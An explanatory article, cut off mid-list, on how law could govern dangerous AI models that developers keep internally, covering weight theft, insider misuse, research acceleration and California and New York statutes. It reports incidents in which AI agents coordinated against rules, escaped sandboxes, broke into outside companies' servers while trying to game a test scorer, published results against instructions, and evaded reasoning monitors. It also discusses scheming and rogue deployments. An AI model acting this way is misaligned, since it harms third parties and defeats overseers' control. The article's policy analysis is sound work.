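# Regulating dangerous AI models kept for internal use

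## What is internal retention of a dangerous model?

A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) retains a model when it keeps the trained model's files, whether or not anyone runs them. The retention is internal as long as nobody outside the company has a copy or can use the model. Every developer does this for a time, since training ends before release begins. This has become a legal question because some recent models have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as the ability to help substantially with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A company that finds such an ability in its own model may decide not to sell it but still test it or use it internally. Much of the law on AI consists of release-triggered rules, which impose duties only once a company sells a model, shares it or opens it to outsiders. There is still dispute over whether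 the law should also govern a model that never leaves its developer, and how it could.

### From a stored file to a public model

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's answers improve. After training, the weights are a set of files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, although running a model of that size takes a lot of specialised hardware. A copy works exactly as well as the original, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

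Between the stored files and a fully public model lie several steps:

| Step | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Nobody | The developer |
| Internal testing | Staff who measure its abilities or its safety | The developer |
| Internal use | Staff, for the developer's own work, such as writing code or doing research | The developer |
| Access for selected outsiders | Staff and a chosen group of organisations | The developer |
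| Public access through a service | Anyone who signs up, on the developer's terms | The developer |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Anyone who downloads them |

A model no longer meets the "no external transfer" condition once its release goes beyond internal use. An external transfer gives anyone outside the developer either the weights or access to the model. Developers usually give access first and keep the weights on their own machines until the last stage of release. A law based only on where the weights are stored would therefore treat a chatbot with millions of users the same as a model locked in storage.

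In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic judged its Claude model Mythos Preview too powerful for the general public and opened it to roughly 50 vetted organisations, as Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* reports. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5, which thezvi's *AI #172* described as a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards.

The boundaries of internal retention are not always clear in practice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Apollo Research, defines "internal deployment" as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This covers both testing and everyday work, and an engineer who has a new model repair some code and notes how well it did is arguably doing both. Government laboratories and independent evaluators that run their own questions through the model are outsiders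 too, so a developer that took "no external transfer" literally would also rule out independent testing. A model's output can also leave the company while the model stays inside. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news outlet Axios, says an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. People who read the proof did not receive the model's weights or access to the model.

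### Why the danger does not sit in the weights alone

A model's capabilities depend on its prompts, databases, tools and computing power as well as its weights. Stix and colleagues count the prompts and databases that a model draws on as part of an AI "system" because these strongly influence what it can do. A model that can search the web, run programs and operate laboratory software can accomplish things that the same weights cannot when limited to exchanging text. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their own models as ordinary users have. The figure is a loose guess, but it is plausible that the companies use more.

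Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can switch these programs off, and often has good reason to. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic acknowledged in a research post that some evaluations run with the standard safeguards disabled, to measure how the model behaves without them. The company's testers can therefore face a more dangerous system than its customers do, even when both use the same weights. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by fast.ai, argues more generally that a public service gives its users "a small window into the full model", which is always more powerful than the service.

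To call a model dangerous is to make a claim about certain weights in a certain configuration. A rule about use can be based on the configuration that staff work with. It makes sense to base a rule about possession on the weights with good tools and no safeguards, because the holder can remove the filters at any time and most of the refusals with some further training.

### What a law can regulate

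A legislature can attach a duty to any of four acts.

- **Developing.** The duty falls on the training of the model, before anyone has a finished file. A permit for training runs above a certain size would be such a rule.
- **Possessing.** The duty applies because someone holds the weights, even if nobody ever runs them. It is a possession rule, and it needs no transfer.
- **Using.** The duty begins when someone runs the model, and may differ between a safety test and ordinary work.
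- **Transferring.** The duty begins when outsiders receive the weights or access. Release-triggered rules belong here.

Rules on possessing a model come in three strengths. The mildest, disclosure, requires the developer to tell an authority that the model exists, what it can do and how the company guards it. A stricter law sets conditions, such as security requirements or a limit on how many staff have access, and may require a licence to keep the weights. The strictest prohibits possession, which an authority would enforce through a deletion order, a binding instruction to destroy the weights and all copies.

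Existing rules come closest to the mild end. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identifies duties to report the risks of internal use in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and explains how companies can write the reports. These disclosure duties concern the use of a model, so a company that only stored one might have nothing to report.

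Possession and development are hard to separate, since anyone who trains a model possesses it when training ends. The developer may learn what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. A flat ban on possessing models with a given capability would then put a company in breach before it could know. To be workable, the ban would need either a grace period for testing or a companion rule on training.

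### How far internal models run ahead of public ones

This kind of retention is ordinary practice. Maheshwari and colleagues write that frontier companies, which train the most capable general models, use a new model internally for weeks or months before a possible release. They write that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Outsiders learned of the model slightly earlier than Anthropic intended, through a leak that thezvi covered at the time in *AI #162*.

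The fullest account of models kept inside a company came in November 2026 from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The material included three recent unreleased models, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. METR also came across an unreleased model from 2022. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR regards such answers as very weak evidence of how much faster the whole company moves, but they leave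 little doubt that staff were using the newest models.

It is harder to say how much better these models are than the public ones. Jacob Brinton, who has also proposed rules for unreleased models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead on a capability index. His figure is most likely based on a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which plots both the company's public models and its internal ones.

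Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built the original version of this index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to combine results from many tests into one number for each model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 sets of test problems and reports scores for 264 models. Not every model has to take every test, because the method, item response theory, resembles the scoring of school exams in which different pupils sit different papers. Every model has an ability C and every test a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all known scores. The scale has two fixed points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025), a model from Anthropic's competitor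 OpenAI.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which adds hundreds of mostly internal tests. Few scores link the two versions, so hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* warns against comparing Anthropic's numbers directly with the public ones. Anthropic's model reports showed the results only as a plot, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

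With those cautions, a 5-point lead can be converted into months. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a 5-point gain takes a little over four months. It also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. Epoch AI equates that gap with a lag of four months, and with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that ratio, 5 points correspond to two and a half months. A fair estimate of the lead is therefore about two to four months, which is consistent with the "weeks or months" given by Maheshwari and colleagues.

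It would be a mistake to draw stronger conclusions from the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens it to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the size of each step, so 5 points near the top need not represent the same gain in ability as 5 points lower down. An average across many subjects can also hide a leap in one of them, and a leap in a dangerous capability matters more than the average. The underlying scores also come from Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and accepted that its many redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR notes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

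Even a modest gap between internal and public models can mislead outsiders. With internal models included in the data, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From the public models alone, thezvi observes, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the internal models' scores rule this out.

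Some models may never be released. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Mills cited more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates, who said no decision had been made. According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Mills also ties unreleased models to security incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

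Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises a compromise under discussion, in which developers would offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics while keeping the full model internal. On the scale above, this is already a narrow external transfer.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected that some systems would never be released, though they stressed competitive advantage rather than caution as the motive. A company whose best model speeds up its own research gains on its competitors, and it gains more if they cannot use that model. An outsider who knows only that a company has not released a model cannot tell whether the company is being cautious or protecting its advantage.

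### A test case

The company in this example is invented. It is based in California, has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model with 3×10^26 computing operations. Several US laws use 10^26 operations to decide who counts as a frontier developer, and the company is well above that line. Without safeguards, its model gives substantial help with biological weapons. Nobody outside the company has the weights or any access, and the company plans no release. The case has three versions:

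- **Version A:** the weights are in storage, and nobody has run the model since training ended.
- **Version B:** staff run the model, but only to test its abilities and its safety.
- **Version C:** 500 employees use the model for research.

In version A the company could not have measured the dangerous capability, because measuring it means running the model. The example assumes the capability exists. A real regulator would have to infer it from the size of the training run or the abilities of similar models, or order tests, which would turn version A into version B.

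## How can an unreleased model cause harm?

A model that stays inside its developer can still harm people outside the company in four main ways. A thief could take the weights. An employee, or the company's leaders, could use the model for their own purposes. The model could do something nobody intended, such as breaking into another company's systems, while staff train, test or use it. It could also speed up the company's research so much that its newest models are far more capable than any that governments or the public know about. All of these except theft require someone to run the model.

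In their guide to reporting the risks of internal use, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues group most of the ways an unreleased model can cause harm into two threats, misbehaviour by the AI and misuse by insiders, and consider means, motive and opportunity for each. A model's means are its abilities, for instance at programming. Evidence of its motive comes from tests that tempt it to cheat and from logs of past misbehaviour. Its opportunity depends on which systems it can reach and how closely staff watch it. An employee's means are the help the internal model gives beyond what public models offer. The result may be sabotage of the company's AI research, direct misuse such as in a biological attack, or an unauthorised copy of the weights. Harm requires all three factors, so a company unsure of a model's motives can still reduce the risk by limiting its opportunities.

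The scheme leaves out hackers without inside help, which makes sense in a guide to internal use. But a rule about possession has to account for them, because they threaten even a model that nobody runs.

### Why internal versions have fewer safeguards and wider access

Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so they remain when developers switch off the model's filters for a test. Developers therefore also make "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual refusals. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic gave people such a variant of Mythos Preview and measured how much it helped them with virology protocols. The comparison groups had either an older model or no AI.

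Internal models also have access to systems that customers never touch. A model that does AI research needs the company's code, its training machines and enough computing power to run experiments. It may also work on security controls or on the tests that later models must pass. A mistake or a deliberate act there can do more damage than it would in a customer's chat window, and fewer outsiders could notice it.

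Some gaps in the safeguards are accidental. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the filters did not cover its contractors, who had 133 million exchanges without them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and marked down its past assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it still rates the risk no higher than "low".

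### Theft of the weights

To steal an unreleased model, a thief must get into the machines that hold its weights, perhaps through a hacked account, a bribed employee or a careless supplier, and then copy out what may be terabytes of data without setting off an alarm. Most amateurs lack the hardware to run the model, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could obtain it. The stolen copy would not have the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer could not recall it.

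The best-known study of this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. They described 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights and five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to protect against the most capable states. They concluded that reaching that level would take much more investment over several years. The study predates all the models discussed here, so it is a useful guide to the kinds of attack but a poor one to how well companies now resist them.

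Recent evidence on how well AI companies secure their model weights is thin. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, from July 2026, calls the companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly", but doesn't grade any of them individually. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report spends about two of its more than 100 pages on model weight security. The most concrete evidence came in July, when OpenAI's own agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters during testing. OpenAI's summary of the incident doesn't mention any copying of weights, but a skilled human intruder with a similar model might gain the same access.

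No developer has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of an unreleased frontier model, but people have used a restricted model without authorisation. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos after a chain of breaches at suppliers of third-party tools. The Next Web, which may be describing the same episode, reports that contractors used Mythos Preview without authorisation for about two weeks and took no weights. Anthropic could close off this kind of access once it knew about it. Mythos Preview was also already open to selected organisations, so the case is better evidence of how restricted access fails than of the risks from a model kept entirely inside a company.

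Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is at least as hard to steal as a public one, and possibly harder. But they expect internal models to become more attractive targets as their lead over public models grows, because a spy agency has much more reason to steal the best model when it cannot rent one nearly as good.

### Misuse by insiders

An employee who wants to misuse a model may not have to break in, because staff who run helpful-only variants already have access to the dangerous version. Delaney and colleagues point out that such a model makes the old problem of malicious employees more serious, since it gives them a powerful tool and is itself worth stealing. An employee working with a foreign government could copy the weights. One acting alone could get the model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or secretly alter the model so that its successors inherit a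 flaw.

The evidence mostly shows that insiders have had opportunities to misuse unreleased models. Anthropic's contractors could use models without the biological filters for eleven months, and the contractors who used Mythos Preview had not been cleared to do so. No public record shows an insider using a withheld model to cause mass harm. That is mildly reassuring, but a company that overlooked missing filters for eleven months might also fail to notice an employee who was careful to hide misuse.

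Company leaders are a harder case, because they decide who has access and can exempt themselves. Stix and colleagues describe how internal use could let a company accumulate power undetected. The company's best model does work that would otherwise require scarce, expensive researchers. That work produces a better model, and the company pulls further ahead of its rivals and the state. They argue that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. This could happen even if the leaders did not intend it from the start.

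One check on anyone who wants to seize power has always been the need for many people's help, since staff can refuse, resign or talk to the press. A model that could replace most of those staff would weaken this check. No known case comes close to this, and the argument depends on models that can run long projects with little human help. The risk matters for regulation because vetting and access limits, the usual remedies for insider threats, do little when the people in charge of those measures are the threat.

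### Models that act outside their limits

Harm usually starts with an ordinary task. Staff give a model a goal, tools and a lot of computing power, and the goal turns out to be very hard or impossible. The model looks for another way to succeed, finds a weakness in the barriers around it and reaches systems unrelated to the task. If nobody is watching closely, it may continue for days.

**The break-in at Hugging Face.** In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the trouble to an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI ran many copies of this model as agents, programs that let a model plan its own steps and use tools.

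Many agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents were not permitted to communicate, but they found a way to do so, reached the internet and began to look for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers who investigated at OpenAI's offices counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, while others saw the messages and declined.

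The damage was real but limited. OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained complete control of at least one machine, obtained passwords, other credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an earlier statement that they also used four accounts on other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

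Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. It stopped the activity on its own systems and disclosed the incident on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. But OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents then disrupted a shared internal service so badly that it went down on 4 July, but OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

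OpenAI and METR differ slightly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses that they were looking for ready-made solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had solved the tasks honestly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither describes harming Hugging Face as a goal.

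METR's figures deserve some caution. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and lacked a small part of the relevant messages. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that any undisclosed removals were not important to its conclusions.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT, which the original test lacked, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its existing monitoring, which it had not applied to that test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Testers have a good reason to switch off refusals, which would hide what a model can do, but much less reason to leave off a monitor that only alerts staff, since it need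 not affect the measurement.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and within a day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected.

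In a later assessment Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and more detail on the others:

| Model | What it did to outside systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials, opened a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
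| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

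None of the affected organisations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out that the earliest of the three incidents, in April, went undetected for about three months, and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which staff came across in August while collecting records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else of similar severity.

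Anthropic at first saw these events more as operational failures than as faults in the models, because the models believed they were in a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that view. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The internal model may have stopped only by luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

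The same assessment shows a limit to monitoring. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Other safeguards, including the filters on a released model, would have blocked the attack. OpenAI's confidence in its own monitoring may be justified for the July incident, but it is less reliable for future incidents.

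In a related incident, testers at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

**Misbehaviour in everyday internal use.** Models have also misbehaved in ordinary work, though the known cases are milder than those in cybersecurity tests, where the model is told to attack something. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, known for its ability in mathematics, posted its test results on a public website despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

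Early in 2026, METR examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. The Decoder adds that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. The finding covers only minimal deployments that agents could plausibly start, and an agent that briefly hides a process from its supervisors is still far from one that can survive a determined effort to shut it down.

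Sabotage would be much harder to notice than a break-in. A model that helps to build its successor could hide an inconvenient result, steer researchers towards the wrong experiment, or corrupt the data that later models learn from. Researchers expect many experiments to fail, so a deliberate failure would not stand out. No developer has confirmed a case of serious damage from such sabotage, but most of the incidents that have come to light left obvious traces, such as a compromised server or a public post.

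### Faster research that outsiders cannot see

A company can use its best internal model to write code, run experiments and check results. If this brings the next model sooner, and the next model is better at the same work, progress speeds up again. Outsiders see only the models that the company releases or chooses to describe. Governments then have less time to prepare for a new dangerous capability, and may first learn of it when the model is stolen or the company loses control of it. The company's staff also have less time to check each model before it helps build the next one.

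Stix and colleagues are particularly concerned about scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that did much of a company's research would gain resources and influence by doing its job, while the people who might have caught it came to depend more and more on its work. This goes well beyond the 2026 incidents, in which the models pursued the tasks they had been given and their written reasoning largely showed what they were doing.

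The use of AI in research has grown. OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write code with AI a hundredfold in six months, Transformer reports, and Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code. In September 2026 Anthropic published a more demanding measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures warrant caution.

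Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but does not yet believe AI has doubled its speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. Claude does help with the rest, so the true figure could be higher, but experiments still have to wait for computing power, and people still have to decide which ones are worth running.

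Anthropic's finding covers the period up to mid-July, and the company is less certain of it than it was of earlier ones. Its most useful tests of research ability have become too easy for its models, so a high score no longer shows how close they are to doing research alone. METR later found that Anthropic's scores on the capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which suggests that progress has sped up. But the index does not measure research speed, and larger training runs could account for some of the rise.

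What outsiders can learn still depends largely on the company. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had Model 2, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic had no plan to release it. A developer that disclosed nothing might have an equally strong model without outsiders knowing.

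### What the evidence means for the test case

In version A, where the invented company's weights sit in storage, theft is the main danger, because a stored model cannot break into anything or speed up research. The nearest real example is the model behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI later deactivated, encrypted and closed to its researchers. Whether such a model is safe depends on who can reach the files and the keys. The public evidence doesn't show how likely theft is, since there are no confirmed cases but also few independent checks on security. The company's leaders could also quickly move the model from storage into use, and people outside the company might not know.

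Version B has the strongest evidence of actual harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and at least two of them were research models that the public had never used. But the danger depends on the kind of test. Those models had tools, a long time to work and instructions to attack something. If the invented company only asks its model written questions about biology, on a machine with no tools and no outside connection, a similar break-in is very unlikely. A malicious tester could still use the answers to cause harm.

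All four kinds of harm are possible in version C, where 500 employees use the model for research. More people have access, the model works on more important systems, and it may help to build its successor. The direct evidence is weaker than for testing. It consists of an unauthorised post, METR's finding about minimal rogue deployments, and a modest but growing effect on research speed. Everyday use may even have better monitoring than testing. Before July, OpenAI was monitoring a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had no such monitoring.

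## Do existing laws reach unreleased models?

Some existing laws cover unreleased models, but their requirements are light. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to manage the risks of models they use internally. The European Union's AI Act may also cover such models, but its wording is ambiguous. China's main rules on generative AI exempt them. None of these laws prohibits a company from keeping a dangerous model or using it internally, and the American laws let the company write most of the standards it must meet.

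### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither definition depends on whether the developer releases the model, so the invented company in the test case is a large frontier developer even if it never sells its model.

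Some of a company's duties apply only when it deploys a model. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of third parties, so Anthropic most likely deployed Mythos Preview when it gave selected organisations access. Giving third parties access mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment, so a company can send an unreleased model to independent testers without taking on those duties.

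The main such duty is a public transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A developer does not have to publish this report for an unreleased model, so the public may not learn that the model exists.

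Other duties apply regardless of release. Every large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk from its frontier models. The law lists ten topics for the framework, and four of them matter most for a model that stays inside the company:

- how the developer finds out whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
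- how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it;
- how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

The California Legislature also defined catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Under this definition, a developer can create a catastrophic risk with a model that nobody runs. Developers' duty to describe how they secure unreleased weights clearly covers version A of the test case, where the weights are in storage.

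A large developer must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, which it can do by notifying the office in writing. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so state officials may learn of risks from an unreleased model without the public knowing about them.

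The protection this gives depends on the company's framework. The law requires a company to describe its approach and keep to it, but sets no minimum level of security and no capability at which the company must stop using a model. A company can therefore comply by promising little and doing little, and it has a reason to do so, because falling short of a more ambitious promise would break the law. Publication weakens this incentive somewhat, because outsiders can compare frameworks and criticise the weak ones.

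The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of the invented company's annual revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The law does not provide for orders to stop using a model or to delete it.

The revenue test creates a further gap. Legislators wanted it to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it can also spare a company at the frontier that earns little because it keeps its models to itself. A well-funded laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no framework and sends no summaries. It must still report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

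### What "extensively" leaves open

The legislature did not define "extensively". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply they build it into other systems, or how heavily the company relies on its output.

These measures can give opposite answers. Suppose five engineers at the invented company let the model run experiments day and night on thousands of chips and write much of the training code for its successor. This is a small trial by headcount, but it is among the most extensive uses the company could make of the model by computing power or reliance. If 500 employees instead each used the model once a week to tidy up their emails, the headcount would be much higher but the risk would probably be much lower. A company that wants to put off its review can pick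 whichever measure lets it do so.

The word "extensive" appears in only one of SB 53's clauses on internal use, the one about reviewing assessments and safeguards as part of a decision. Kwon and Casper therefore overstate the problem somewhat when they describe "extensive" internal use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. A company must manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state even if its use is not "extensive". But the review is the only safeguard check the law calls for before a company puts a model to wide internal use, so a company that can define "extensive" can also decide when that check happens.

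The law does not define "internal use" either, and this matters more for version B. Testing by outsiders is not deployment, but the law leaves open whether testing by the company's own staff is internal use. The clause on internal use expressly includes the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms, which is close to what happened in several of the 2026 security tests. Excluding testing would be odd, since it has produced the best-documented harm. Still, a company could argue that measuring a model is part of developing it, and that "use" starts when the model does useful work.

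Unless the legislature amends the law, settling these questions would probably require the Attorney General to bring a case and a court to decide it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover "extensively" or "internal use".

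Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to draw a clearer line. One is to look at what the model does, for example whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive systems, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This fits the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description. The other is to set a numerical limit, such as the total computing power the company has used to run the model. This is easier to verify and would catch the five engineers with thousands of chips, but it could also catch a harmless model that does a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that needs only a short run to design a weapon.

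### New York's first and second RAISE Acts

New York came close to a much stronger rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, she reportedly signed the version legislators had passed in the spring, after they agreed to amend it in January 2026.

That version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others. The definition excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. The bill barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model acting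 on its own.

Together these clauses would have banned some internal use. Using Version C for research by 500 employees would have been unlawful if it created an unreasonable risk of that kind. The exception for "developing the frontier model" appears to cover work on that model, not work that uses it to build another, though the company might have argued otherwise. The use of Version B would have been exempt as evaluation, and the ban would not have applied to Version A because nobody was using it.

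The penalties were also ten times as high as the current ones, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could ask a court to order a company to stop. The law defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training, so a laboratory could qualify even if it had no revenue.

New York's replacement law is much closer to California's. The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January repealed the earlier article and wrote a new one. Under the new article, a model is deployed only when it is made available to a third party, and the ban on deployment with unreasonable risk has been removed. The state's published code lists the new article as effective from 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the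 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that penalties are lower and that the later date gives developers more time to prepare.

The new article repeats California's clauses on internal use, unreleased weights and "extensively" almost word for word. It differs in several ways that affect unreleased models:

- **Schedule of summaries.** A developer can depart from the three-month default only if the state office agrees.
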